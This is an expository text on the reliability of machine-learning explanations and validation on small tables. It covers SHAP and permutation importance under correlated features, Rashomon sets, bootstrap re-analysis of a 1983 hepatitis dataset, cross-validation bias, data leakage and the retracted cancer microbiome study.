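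Mayo agrees with Hitchcock and Sober that timing doesn't matter in itself, but their standards differ on what a successful prediction supports. Suppose the rule "malaise and anorexia, therefore survives" correctly predicted survival in a new group of patients. That would be good evidence that the rule predicts well, but it would hardly test whether anorexia has anything to do with survival, because a rule using malaise alone makes almost the same predictions. By Mayo's standard, the anorexia part of the rule would still have no support.

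### How the answer changes with the claim

An extracted rule can be a discovery about the model as soon as someone extracts it. The claim "TabPFN gives survival a probability of at least 0.8 for this probe" is like the class average, because the analyst derived it from the same output that makes it true. Such a claim can still be wrong, for example when software approximates a SHAP value or when someone describes a single probe as the model's general behaviour. Data from more patients wouldn't fix either error, since the claim is about the model.

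As a claim about the population, the rule is a hypothesis that already has some evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how many candidates the search considered and how easily one of them could have passed by chance, so prediction and accommodation differ most for this claim. The claim does not require a mechanism. If patients with malaise and anorexia keep surviving more often than others in new samples from the same population, the association is real whatever explains it, and Oh and Jin's argument gives no reason to deny it.

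A causal claim needs more support than a successful prediction like Penny's. Suppose an analyst found in half of the hepatitis table that treated patients survived less often, then correctly predicted the same for the other half. That would make overfitting a less likely explanation. But if doctors gave antivirals to the sicker patients, that would affect both halves, and the prediction could come true even if the drugs helped.

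## Checking that a pattern does not depend on one model or one sample

Collecting a new group of hepatitis patients would take years, so it makes sense to start with checks that need only the existing table. The analyst changes something that shouldn't matter (the type of model, the random seed, the explanation method or the particular rows) and looks for the pattern again. If the pattern disappears, it probably came from the choice that changed. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, call persistence under such changes stability and argue that an explanation must be stable before anyone can rely on it.

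Many explanations of a trained model change when the model is trained on a different sample of the same data. Gan and colleagues tested this on a range of public tables. From each table they drew 100 random samples of 70% of the rows, trained models on every sample, and compared the resulting rankings of features by importance. On one table of DNA sequencing data, permutation importance with a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) gave nearly the same ranking each time, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical. Every other method scored below 0.3. A model's accuracy didn't indicate how stable its rankings were, because models with similar accuracy often differed widely in stability. Simple models weren't consistently more stable than complex ones either. The study didn't cover extracted rules, which may be more or less stable than these rankings.

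Changing the model can also change the conclusion, even when the data stay the same. *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism* lists the ten most important predictors of blood clots in hospital patients for each of three models. Having a central line, a catheter in a large vein, ranked first in two models but was not in the random forest's top ten. However, importance was measured differently for the random forest, so the disagreement may come from the measures rather than the models. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, recommend methods that work on any model because an analyst can apply the same measure to several types of model and see whether the answer stays the same.

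### Whether the explanation matches the model

Computer scientists usually use the term "fidelity" for what Oh and Jin call faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model computes. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, suggest two ways to check it. If the explanation is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, the analyst can count how often it makes the same prediction as the original model. Otherwise, the analyst can alter the features that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's prediction changes accordingly.

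An explanation's agreement with a model, like accuracy, should be compared with a base rate. If a model predicts survival for 90% of patients, the explanation "everyone survives" agrees with it 90% of the time.

A TabProbe rule is based on the model's predictions for one artificial row. To check how well the rule describes the model's behaviour on real patients, an analyst could remove each of the 92 patients with malaise and anorexia from the table in turn, have the model predict that patient's probability of survival, and count how many of the predictions are at least 0.8.

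### Two columns with nearly the same information

Correlated features cause much of the instability. Suppose two laboratories measure bilirubin in the same blood samples, and the dataset has a column for each laboratory. Let $a$ and $b$ be a patient's two readings, with both columns scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The models $2a$, $2b$ and $a+b$ make almost the same prediction for every patient, but their explanations differ. The table gives SHAP values for a patient with $a = b = 1$, and permutation importance as the increase in squared error.

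| Model | Marginal SHAP ($a$, $b$) | Conditional SHAP ($a$, $b$) | Permutation importance ($a$, $b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 8, 0 |
| $2b$ | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 8 |
| $a+b$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Marginal SHAP fills in the features it hasn't yet added with values drawn from all rows, regardless of the patient's known values, while conditional SHAP draws them from patients who resemble this one on the known features.

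Take the model $2a$ and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the readings. If conditional SHAP adds $a$ first, the prediction rises from 0 to 2 and $b$ then adds nothing. If it adds $b$ first, the expected prediction rises to $2\rho$, because a patient with a high reading from one laboratory probably has a high reading from the other. Adding $a$ then contributes the remaining $2 - 2\rho$. The averages over the two orders are

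$$\phi_a = 2-\rho \qquad \phi_b = \rho$$

With $\rho$ close to 1, each column gets about half the credit, although the model never uses $b$.

Permutation importance can understate how much a model relies on a signal when two columns share it. Shuffling a column with weight $w$ raises the expected squared error by $2w^2$, provided the model's errors are unrelated to the column. The model $2a$ therefore gives $a$ a score of 8, but $a+b$ gives each column a score of only 2, for a total of 4. Measuring importance by retraining the model without one column understates it even more, because the remaining column replaces the one removed and both look nearly useless.

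Shuffling both columns together, in the same order, brings the score back to 8. An analyst should therefore look for strongly correlated columns first and treat them as a group, as Yang and Liu also recommend. The resulting pattern is that bilirubin matters, but it doesn't show which laboratory's reading matters.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version of SHAP is right in general, because the two answer different questions. Some critics object that the conditional version can credit a feature the model never uses. Others object that the marginal version tests the model on impossible rows, such as one with a high bilirubin reading from one laboratory and a low reading from the other.

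Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no credit. Conditional SHAP gave it some, and reduced the credit of the other features, because body mass index is correlated with them. Crediting body mass index is a mistake if we want to know which features the model uses, but it is useful for checking whether a model depends indirectly on a feature that its developers deliberately excluded.

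Two further experiments show when each version works better. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults, then changed each applicant's features to average values, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the marginal ranking, so applicants who want to know why the model rejected them should get that version. This is also the kind of fidelity test that Yang and Liu describe.

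The other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and generated an artificial drug response from them, so they knew which genes mattered. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP. Marginal SHAP did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP took six hours.

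For a small medical dataset, the conditional version is usually closer to what the researcher wants to know. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly distinguish auditing a model from learning about the phenomenon. But because the conditional version spreads credit among correlated genes, it also credits genes that do nothing. It produces a better list of candidates for laboratory testing, and only that testing can show which gene in a correlated group has the effect.

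### Equally good models that rely on different features

The three bilirubin models are a small example of what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Many models can fit a table about equally well while relying on different features, so an explanation of any one of them partly reflects which one the software happened to return.

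*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) proposes reporting a variable's importance across all the models that predict well.

1. Choose a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss, or average error, is at most $\epsilon$ above the reference model's:

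$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}L(f) \le \mathbb{E}L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon\}$$

2. For each model in the set, divide its loss after scrambling the feature by its loss before. This ratio is the model reliance, $MR(f)$. A value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss.

3. Report the smallest and largest values in the set. Fisher and colleagues call this range the model class reliance.

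If the whole range lies well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature. If the range stays close to 1, none of them relies on it much. If it runs from 1 to a high value, we can't tell from the table whether the feature is important.

In the bilirubin example, suppose the squared error before shuffling is 4. The model $2b$ has a reliance of 1 on column $a$, the model $a+b$ has 1.5, and $2a$ has 3. If the class excludes negative weights, the range for $a$ is 1 to 3. If it allows them, it also includes $3a-b$, which predicts almost the same thing and has a reliance of 5.5. A reported range depends on the class and the tolerance, so the analyst has to choose and state both. Fisher and colleagues regarded calculating the range for neural networks as an open problem.

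Recent tools often approximate the idea by counting. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) saves 1,000 near-optimal models fitted to an artificial dataset and records how often each feature appears in them. It found two correlated features of similar importance that could replace each other. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) has a dashboard that shows one model's top three features beside the three that most near-optimal models rank highest.

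#### Results on small tables

In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) describe a program that lists decision trees from best to worst. They measured a feature's importance by how much worse the best trees became without it. Then they compared the top five features from the single best tree, the best 100 trees and the best 10,000, using 20 resampled copies of each of 29 tables.

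For most tables, the best 100 trees gave nearly the same top five features as the best 10,000. One exception was a hepatitis table with 137 rows, probably a reduced version of the one with 155. Its best tree scored 0.2 for agreement with the 10,000, and its best 100 scored 0.4, the lowest of all the tables. Arslan and colleagues call the score a Jaccard index (shared features divided by all features in either list), but the values come in steps of 0.2, which suggests that they are the share of the five features in common. If so, an analyst who explained only the best hepatitis tree would have named just one of the five features that matter most across the 10,000 trees. Few rows can't be the only cause, since a table with 70 rows scored 1.0 and 0.8 on the same comparisons.

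Neural networks show a similar spread. For *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations* (2026), Kaden, Karimi and colleagues trained 100 very small networks on each of three tables with 210 to 768 rows. Networks that performed about equally well fell into two or three groups with different rankings of feature importance. Two ways of measuring importance also produced different groups, with agreement of 0.07 to 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a table of wheat seeds, the networks were right 99.7% of the time, yet the two measures' rankings had a correlation of only 0.53. Kaden and colleagues suggest showing the two or three rankings to experts in the field, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the ranking they prefer as confirmed.

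### Repeating the analysis on resampled rows

The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron invented in 1977, imitates drawing a new sample by drawing rows from the old one. It can be used to check a pattern as follows.

1. Write down the whole analysis as a procedure that a computer can repeat, including any early step that discarded features or chose thresholds.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all. A copy of the hepatitis table contains about 98 of the 155 patients on average.
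3. Run the entire procedure on the copy.
4. Record whether the pattern appears, and how strong it is.
5. Repeat a few hundred times and report both the share of copies with the pattern and the spread of its strength. With 500 copies, the random error in a share near 50% is about two percentage points.

The spread in importance scores matters because a ranking can look more stable than it is. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* reports that the same three features ranked highest when researchers applied appendicitis models from one German hospital to children at another, but the scores varied considerably more across bootstrap copies at the second hospital.

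The share of copies in which a feature passes is also hard to judge without a comparison. If the procedure is a single significance test at the 5% level, a feature with a p-value of exactly 0.05 in the original table will pass in about half of the copies, because their results scatter around the original one. A feature with a p-value of 0.003 will pass in about 84%. A feature unrelated to the outcome will pass in about 17% on average, rather than 5%, because each copy contains the chance association in the original table and adds chance variation of its own.

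The malaise and anorexia rule would pass the 80% confidence threshold in almost every copy, because its confidence is well above that, at 91.3%. But about 37% of copies lack the one patient with malaise whom the anorexia condition excludes, and in those copies the condition has no effect.

The rule "no enlarged liver, therefore survives" would also pass the 80% threshold in roughly nine out of ten resampled copies, even though liver size improved the fit too little to justify a parameter under AIC. The rule is stable mainly because most patients survive. Resampling should instead test the difference in survival rates between patients who meet a rule's conditions and those who don't.

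### The hepatitis analysis of 1983

The hepatitis table was one of the first examples of this check. In *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation* (1983), Efron and Gong started from an analysis by Peter Gregory, the Stanford physician who supplied the data. (They count 33 deaths and 122 survivors, one more death than the archive.) Gregory had reduced 19 features to four using logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability.

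1. It tested each feature separately at the 5% level. Thirteen passed, with albumin, a blood protein, showing the strongest association. Anorexia failed.
2. It added the 13 features to a joint model one at a time until no further feature reached the 10% level. This left ascites, histology (the examination of liver tissue), bilirubin, malaise and age.
3. It repeated this with the five features at the 5% level, which removed age.

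The final model misclassified 21 of the 133 patients with complete data on the four features, or 15.8%. Efron and Gong then ran all three steps on 500 bootstrap copies. They estimated that the true error rate was about 4.5 percentage points higher, at 20.3%. Based on their counts, predicting survival for everyone would have been wrong 21.3% of the time.

The selected features changed a great deal from copy to copy.

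| Feature in the original model | Share of 500 copies that selected it |
|---|---|
| Histology | 59% |
| Bilirubin | 48% |
| Ascites | 37% |
| Malaise | 35% |

No other feature appeared in more than half of the copies. Efron and Gong wrote that no theory existed for interpreting these results, but that the results "certainly discourage confidence" that the four predictors were causes.

Diaconis and Efron (1983), in *Computer-Intensive Methods in Statistics*, list the features selected in the last ten copies. None matches the original selection of four features. Two copies selected a single feature, ascites in one and bilirubin in the other, while another selected six. They concluded that the original selection "cannot be taken very seriously". They also call the most frequently selected feature "physician's prognosis", not histology. If that name is right, the most stable result in the table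 is that doctors' prognoses helped predict which patients would die.

These frequencies are weak evidence against any single association. Patients with the rarer ascites value died so much more often that the difference would appear in practically every copy. Ascites still made the final model only 37% of the time, probably because albumin, bilirubin and other signs of a failing liver carry much of the same information and could take its place. Albumin had the strongest association at the first step and was gone by the end of the second. The bootstrap does undermine the claim that these four features matter and the other 15 don't.

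### Stability selection and the stability principle

Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann turned selection frequencies into a formal method in "Stability Selection" (2010). The analyst draws many random halves of the table, runs a selection procedure such as the lasso on each, and keeps only the features that it selects in at least a share $\pi$ of them, usually between 60% and 90%. If $p$ is the number of features and $q$ the average number selected per half, the expected number of false selections $V$ satisfies

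$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

The proof assumes that the procedure does no worse than random guessing and is equally likely to pick any of the irrelevant features. Correlations like those among the liver measurements make the second assumption doubtful.

The guarantee is also weak for a table with few columns. With 19 features, four features selected per half and a strict threshold of 90%, the bound is 16/(0.8 × 19), or about one false selection. With 1,000 features and the same settings, it would be 0.02. None of the four hepatitis features reached 60% in Efron and Gong's copies, but the comparison is rough because they used full-sized copies and a different selection procedure.

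Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier proposed a broader standard in "Veridical Data Science" (2020). Under their stability principle, researchers check whether a conclusion still holds after reasonable changes at every stage of an analysis, including how they framed the question, cleaned the data and chose a model. Besides resampling the rows, an analyst of the hepatitis table might compare different ways of filling in the missing values. Yu and Kumbier want researchers to explain why the changes they tried were reasonable, because anyone can make a result look stable by trying only trivial changes.

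They also require a model to predict well before anyone interprets it. This would stop many analyses of small tables early. If a model has an estimated error rate of 20.3% and a constant guess has one of 21.3%, accuracy alone gives little reason to ask which features the model relies on.

### Errors that every model and every copy share

A method can be stable and still be wrong. Ranking the columns alphabetically, for example, would give the same order on every sample. Gan and colleagues found that clustering methods, which sort cases into groups without being given the correct groups, scored 0 for accuracy on a breast cancer table after the usual steps to reduce its number of columns. The groups were still moderately stable.

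Every bootstrap copy is drawn from the same 155 patients, so it repeats any flaws in their data. If someone swapped the codes for "yes" and "no" in the malaise column, every model would learn the reversed rule, and the rule would appear in every copy. Any confounding in the antiviral figures would also carry over. The chest radiograph networks would probably have passed this check too, because any copy would have been drawn from images that contained the misleading markers.

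Studying many good models doesn't correct for a variable that is missing from all of them. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) appears to be the first paper to measure variable importance across many good models while also allowing for unmeasured confounders.

A pattern that arose by chance can also be stable. If an analyst searches hundreds of candidate patterns, the strongest one may look strong because of a coincidence among these 155 patients, and most resampled copies of the data will contain the same coincidence.

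## Overfitting and data leakage when there are few rows

Most coincidences among 155 patients won't recur among other patients, so predicting outcomes for new patients is a harder test of a model than giving stable explanations. If its predictions for new patients are no better than the base rate, whatever it learned beyond the base rate is probably noise. A faithful explanation of that model accurately describes the noise, so the patterns in it are not evidence about patients.

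However, accuracy can hide some of a model's skill. In the hepatitis table, 84 of the 93 patients with malaise survived (90%), compared with 39 of the other 62 (63%). Both figures are above 50%, so a model that uses only malaise predicts survival for everyone, and its accuracy equals the base rate. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a better measure here. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A useless model scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Malaise alone scores 0.70, although that figure comes from the same rows that suggested the pattern.

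### The uncertainty of a measured accuracy

Even on held-out data, a measured accuracy is only an estimate. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent rows, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table gives 95% confidence intervals for a measured accuracy of 80%, using Wilson's method, which works better than the simple formula when there are few rows.

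| Test rows | Correct predictions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 7.3 points | 63% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 4.0 points | 71% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1.3 points | 77% to 82% |

All three intervals include 79.4%, the base rate of survival in the hepatitis table. Holding out a fifth of that table gives 31 test rows, with only six or seven deaths. Even an accuracy of 83% on all 155 rows would have an interval of 76% to 88%.

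Cross-validation tests the model on every row once, but its accuracy estimate is less precise than one from 155 separate test rows. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated two overlapping groups and trained a classifier that was right about 75% of the time. He then compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new rows. For 100 rows, he puts the middle 90% of errors within about ten percentage points in either direction, and he finds errors of the same size in real brain-imaging data. If you estimated how often a coin lands heads from 100 tosses, and the true rate was 75%, the equivalent range would be only seven points in either direction. Cross-validation does worse partly because the trained model varies from sample to sample.

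Analysts often use the spread of scores across the folds as an error bar. This makes the result look too precise, because the folds share most of their training rows. In Varoquaux's simulations, such error bars were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted his simulation to the AUC and also found the error bars too narrow.

When scores have large errors, it is easy to find an analysis that scores well by chance. Varoquaux took scans of one person's brain while the person looked at faces and places, and inverted the labels in every other session so that the scans could not predict them. He ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but the best variant reached 71% with only four.

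### High accuracy from pure noise

Chance errors can raise or lower a model's score, but a common mistake in cross-validation biases it upwards. In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) generated tables with 50 columns of random numbers and 20 to 1,000 rows, with the rows split into two equal groups. The columns were unrelated to the groups, so any model's true accuracy was 50%. They ran each validation method 50 times at each table size.

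In one method, they selected the most promising columns and tuned the classifier on all the rows before cross-validating. The accuracy was well above 50%. The excess was largest in the smallest tables, but it was still there at 1,000 rows. When they kept the test rows out of every step, this bias disappeared at every table size. Column selection caused most of the bias. When they selected columns on all the rows but tuned the classifier without the test rows, accuracy was still significantly above 50% at every size. When they selected columns without the test rows but tuned on all the rows, it was close to 50%.

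Suppose an analyst has 50 columns of noise and keeps the ten that differ most between the groups. By a rough calculation, those ten differ by about 1.75 standard errors on average, compared with 0.8 for noise columns in general. Cross-validation can't remove this advantage, because the analyst used the test rows to choose the columns. With 100 rows and a simple classifier, the apparent accuracy would be about 65%.

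Vabalas and colleagues call the flawed method "K-fold CV", but ordinary K-fold cross-validation is sound if the analyst repeats every step inside each fold. Gregory's hepatitis analysis would have had the flaw if he had picked his 13 features from the whole table and then cross-validated only the final model. Efron and Gong avoided the problem by rerunning all three of Gregory's steps on every bootstrap copy.

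This mistake appears to be common in published studies. Vabalas and colleagues surveyed 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. The median study had 80 participants, and the smaller studies reported higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. Flawed validation would produce this pattern, but so would large chance errors combined with a preference for publishing good results, an explanation Varoquaux offers for a similar trend in brain imaging. Larger studies may also include more varied patients, who are harder to classify, and the survey can't show how much each of these causes contributed.

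The same contrast appears in liver surgery. *Predicting complications after hepatectomy for hepatocellular carcinoma* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that predict liver failure after liver cancer surgery. The best of 12 algorithms trained on 312 patients had an AUC of 0.98 on a random part of the same data, while larger studies using conventional statistics generally scored between 0.78 and 0.82. Zhang and colleagues call for independent replication of the unusually high figure.

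### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation keeps the test rows out of every modeling choice while still using every row. It could work as follows for the hepatitis patients.

1. Split the 155 patients into five outer parts of 31, with about the same number of deaths in each, and set one part aside.
2. Split the remaining 124 patients into inner parts. For each candidate setting of the model, cross-validate on these inner parts, filling in missing values and selecting features afresh each time from the inner training rows.
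3. Choose the setting with the best inner score. Fill in missing values, select features and train a model on all 124 patients with that setting.
4. Apply the model once to the 31 patients set aside, using only the fill-in values and features from step 3.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other four outer parts and combine the results.
6. To get the model for reporting, run steps 2 and 3 on all 155 patients.

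The result of step 5 measures how well the procedure performs, since the five outer runs may well each select a different set of features. It doesn't validate any particular rule that an analyst takes from the final model. Testing such a rule requires a data split made for that purpose.

Nesting removes only the bias, and the estimates of Vabalas and colleagues still varied widely from run to run in small tables. Using more folds leaves more rows for training but fewer for each test. *Predicting Step 2 CK Performance Using Automated Feature Selection and Nested Cross-Validation*, a study of an exam for medical students, used three folds so that each would have a reasonable number of rows.

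### Permutation test of the whole pipeline

A permutation test asks how good a score the same analysis would get if no feature had anything to do with the outcome.

1. Run the whole pipeline on the real table, including feature selection and nested cross-validation, and record the score.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the patients and leave the features alone. The table still has 32 deaths, but they now belong to random patients.
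3. Rerun everything and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 999 times. If $m$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ the number that scored at least as well as the real table, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If 12 of the 999 shuffled tables did as well, for example, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

Rerunning everything matters because any step that fits chance patterns in the real table will also fit them in the shuffled tables. An accuracy of 65% from noise would then look ordinary, because shuffled runs would also reach 65%. An analyst who selects features with the real outcomes and shuffles only afterwards loses this protection. Varoquaux recommends permutation tests as a good control on chance, but his literature search suggested that only about 15% of studies decoding brain scans used them.

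A small p-value here means only that at least one feature probably carries some information about the outcome. That would be expected for the hepatitis table, because ascites is strongly linked with death. The test also misses any leakage of the outcomes into the features before the analysis began. Shuffling breaks that link too, so the leakage makes the real score stand out even more from the shuffled ones.

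### How many rows a prediction model needs

For years, medical researchers planned their studies with a rule of "ten events per variable". An event is a case with the rarer outcome, here a death, so 32 deaths would allow a model with three features. The rule comes largely from simulations that Peduzzi and colleagues published in 1996, in which logistic regression estimates became unreliable with fewer than ten events per variable. Van Smeden and colleagues showed in 2016 that the evidence for ten as a general threshold was weak. The reliability of the estimates also depends on factors such as the strength of the association and the total number of rows.

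Riley and colleagues replaced the rule with a set of calculations, which they summarised for medical researchers in "Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model" (2020). One calculation limits overfitting:

$$n = \frac{k}{(S-1)\,\ln\left(1-R^2/S\right)}$$

$k$ is the number of candidate parameters, including those for features the analyst tries and drops. $S$ is the factor by which the estimated effects would have to shrink to fit new patients, and the usual target is 0.9. $R^2$ (the Cox–Snell version) measures how much the features are likely to improve the fit. If it isn't known in advance, Riley and colleagues suggest assuming 15% of its maximum. For the hepatitis death rate, the assumed value is 0.096.

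With three features, the old rule requires 30 deaths, or about 145 patients, while the formula requires 267 patients. With all 19 features, the formula requires about 1,690, or at least 434 if the features are much more informative and reach half the maximum. Another of the calculations requires 252 patients just to estimate the overall death rate to within five percentage points. With 32 deaths among 155 patients, the hepatitis table barely satisfies the old rule for three features and is too small for any of the newer targets.

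These formulas apply to regression models, and more flexible models need even more data. In simulations by van der Ploeg and colleagues (2014), random forests, neural networks and support vector machines needed more than ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression to perform stably. A small table can still show a large difference between two groups, because comparing counts requires estimating far fewer quantities than fitting a prediction model does.

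### Kinds of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes eight kinds of leakage, including using all the rows to select features. The first example in the table is how Karabulut and colleagues measured the confidence of their rules. The other examples are invented.

| Problem | Kind of leakage | Example with the hepatitis table |
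|---|---|---|
| Training and test rows overlap or interact | No test set | Scoring rules on the 155 patients that produced them |
| | Joint preparation | Filling in missing albumin values with an average over all 155 patients |
| | Joint feature selection | Picking 13 features that go with survival before splitting the table |
| | Duplicates | Entering a patient twice, once in training and once in the test |
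| The model uses a feature it shouldn't have | Illegitimate features | Including a column for care that only dying patients receive |
| The test rows don't represent the population in the claim | Training on the future | Training on patients from 1982 and testing on patients from 1978 |
| | Dependent rows | Training on one visit by a patient and testing on another |
| | Biased test rows | Testing only the 80 patients with complete records, then making a claim about everyone |

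Kapoor and Narayanan count biased test rows as leakage because such rows inflate measured accuracy the way leakage does, although strictly speaking no information leaks. They acknowledge that earlier authors did not count them.

A 2023 count found 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. A running list by the same researchers, on Princeton University's website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at its latest update in May 2024. The list draws on 41 papers that report such errors. Almost a quarter of the total comes from a single survey of legal research, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while a survey in radiology found them in 16 of 62. The total therefore doesn't measure how common leakage is in science as a whole. It is probably an undercount even for the fields on the list, because most of the surveys checked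 only the text of papers and not their code.

A paper with leakage can still reach the right conclusion, so Kapoor and Narayanan also checked whether conclusions hold up once the errors are corrected. They chose civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex models such as random forests were far better than logistic regression. From 124 papers, they kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate rows, and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage, and they were the only ones that claimed an advantage for complex models.

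One of the four papers had filled in missing values in the training and test rows together, and two had incorrectly reused a table with values already filled in. The fourth had used features that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did not perform substantively better than the simpler ones in any of the four. The largest remaining gap in AUC was 0.01, in a paper that had originally reported a gap of 0.14. Filling in values is especially risky for the hepatitis table, where almost half the patients lack at least one. If the program that estimates a missing albumin level uses the outcome column, it may give lower estimates to patients who died, and a model can then predict death from those estimates.

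Nine of the 12 papers compared models without significance tests or error bars. One reported an AUC of 0.85 on test data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for it, and found that the model was not significantly better than the simpler ones it was supposed to outperform.

### The cancer microbiome retraction

Leakage can produce almost perfect results from data with no signal. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (*Nature*, March 2020), Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues looked for microbial DNA in 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection covering 33 types of cancer. They reported that most major types had their own microbial signature, in the blood as well as in the tumour. Most of their models were 95% to 100% accurate. The work helped launch a company,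 Micronoma, and other papers cited it 610 times.

The first sign of a problem was in the patterns the models had learned. For one cancer of the adrenal gland, the most important feature was *Hepandensovirus*, a virus that infects shrimp. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) traced such oddities back to the raw data and found two major errors, rather than rejecting the models because of the oddities alone.

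One error was in how Poore's team counted bacterial DNA. Nearly all the DNA in a tumour sample is human, so the team removed the fragments that matched a human reference genome, but this left more than a million human fragments in the average sample. The team then compared the remaining fragments with a database of microbial genomes. Some of those genomes contain stretches of human DNA by mistake, so the software counted human fragments as bacteria. In bladder cancer samples, the average count for *Streptococcus* was 560,000, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

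The other error was in the normalisation, a step meant to remove differences between laboratories. All but one of the 17,625 samples had a raw count of zero for the shrimp virus. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low, so a model could use the value to identify adrenal cancer.

To test how well a model could classify tumours using only such labels, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, so a model could learn nothing from the raw data. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original team's code on 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes. For the median cancer type, the resulting model identified 94% of the tumours of that type and correctly rejected 90% of the others.

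Gihawi and colleagues couldn't determine exactly where the cancer labels leaked into the data. The leak may have happened even if nobody gave the program the cancer types. Suppose one laboratory supplied mostly adrenal tumours, and the program shifted all of that laboratory's values by −0.2. Every zero from that laboratory would become −0.2, and a model could use that value to predict adrenal tumours. Testing on held-out data wouldn't expose the problem, because the test rows would contain the same shift.

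The original team defended its work in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, February 2024). The team pointed out that the normalisation program had not received the cancer types. Within each sequencing centre, models trained on raw and normalised data performed equally well and relied on similar microbes. Accuracy fell when the team scrambled the labels, and the signatures remained when the team removed human DNA more thoroughly.

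Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A comparison within a centre can't detect a shift that affects every sample there equally. Scrambling the labels after normalisation would reduce accuracy whether the signal came from biology or from the normalisation. The results on raw counts suggest that normalisation was not the only source of signal, but the original raw counts included the misclassified human DNA. The reanalysis with cleaner data was the best answer to the criticism, but *Nature* still retracted the 2020 paper after expert reviewers had considered both sides. It did so on 26 June 2024, with all the authors' agreement, because some of the paper's conclusions "are no longer supported", according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024).

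More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, who wrote one of them, repeated their analysis with an updated method, could not reproduce their results and withdrew the paper (*Retraction Note*).

Later work has found far fewer signatures. *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer* (Gihawi, Wood and Clark, 2025) examined 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer and found that only colorectal tumours had clearly distinct microbes. This result held in two independent datasets. Some narrower associations may be real. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* judged many of the published links unreliable, but confirmed in the laboratory that one bacterium, *Streptococcus anginosus*, makes oral cancer cells grow faster.

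### Pretrained models and synthetic rows

TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, avoids some of these errors. It needs little tuning and often no feature selection, so there are fewer steps in which test rows can influence the model. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that TabPFN outperformed carefully tuned standard methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

But accuracy measured on a small test is imprecise, even when a model predicts better. In Karabulut and colleagues' comparison, classifiers built from TabPFN's rules were one percentage point more accurate than those built from FP-Growth's. The five tables had at most 155 rows each, and so at most 775 in total. Each accuracy therefore has a standard error of at least 1.3 points, and the difference could easily be chance.

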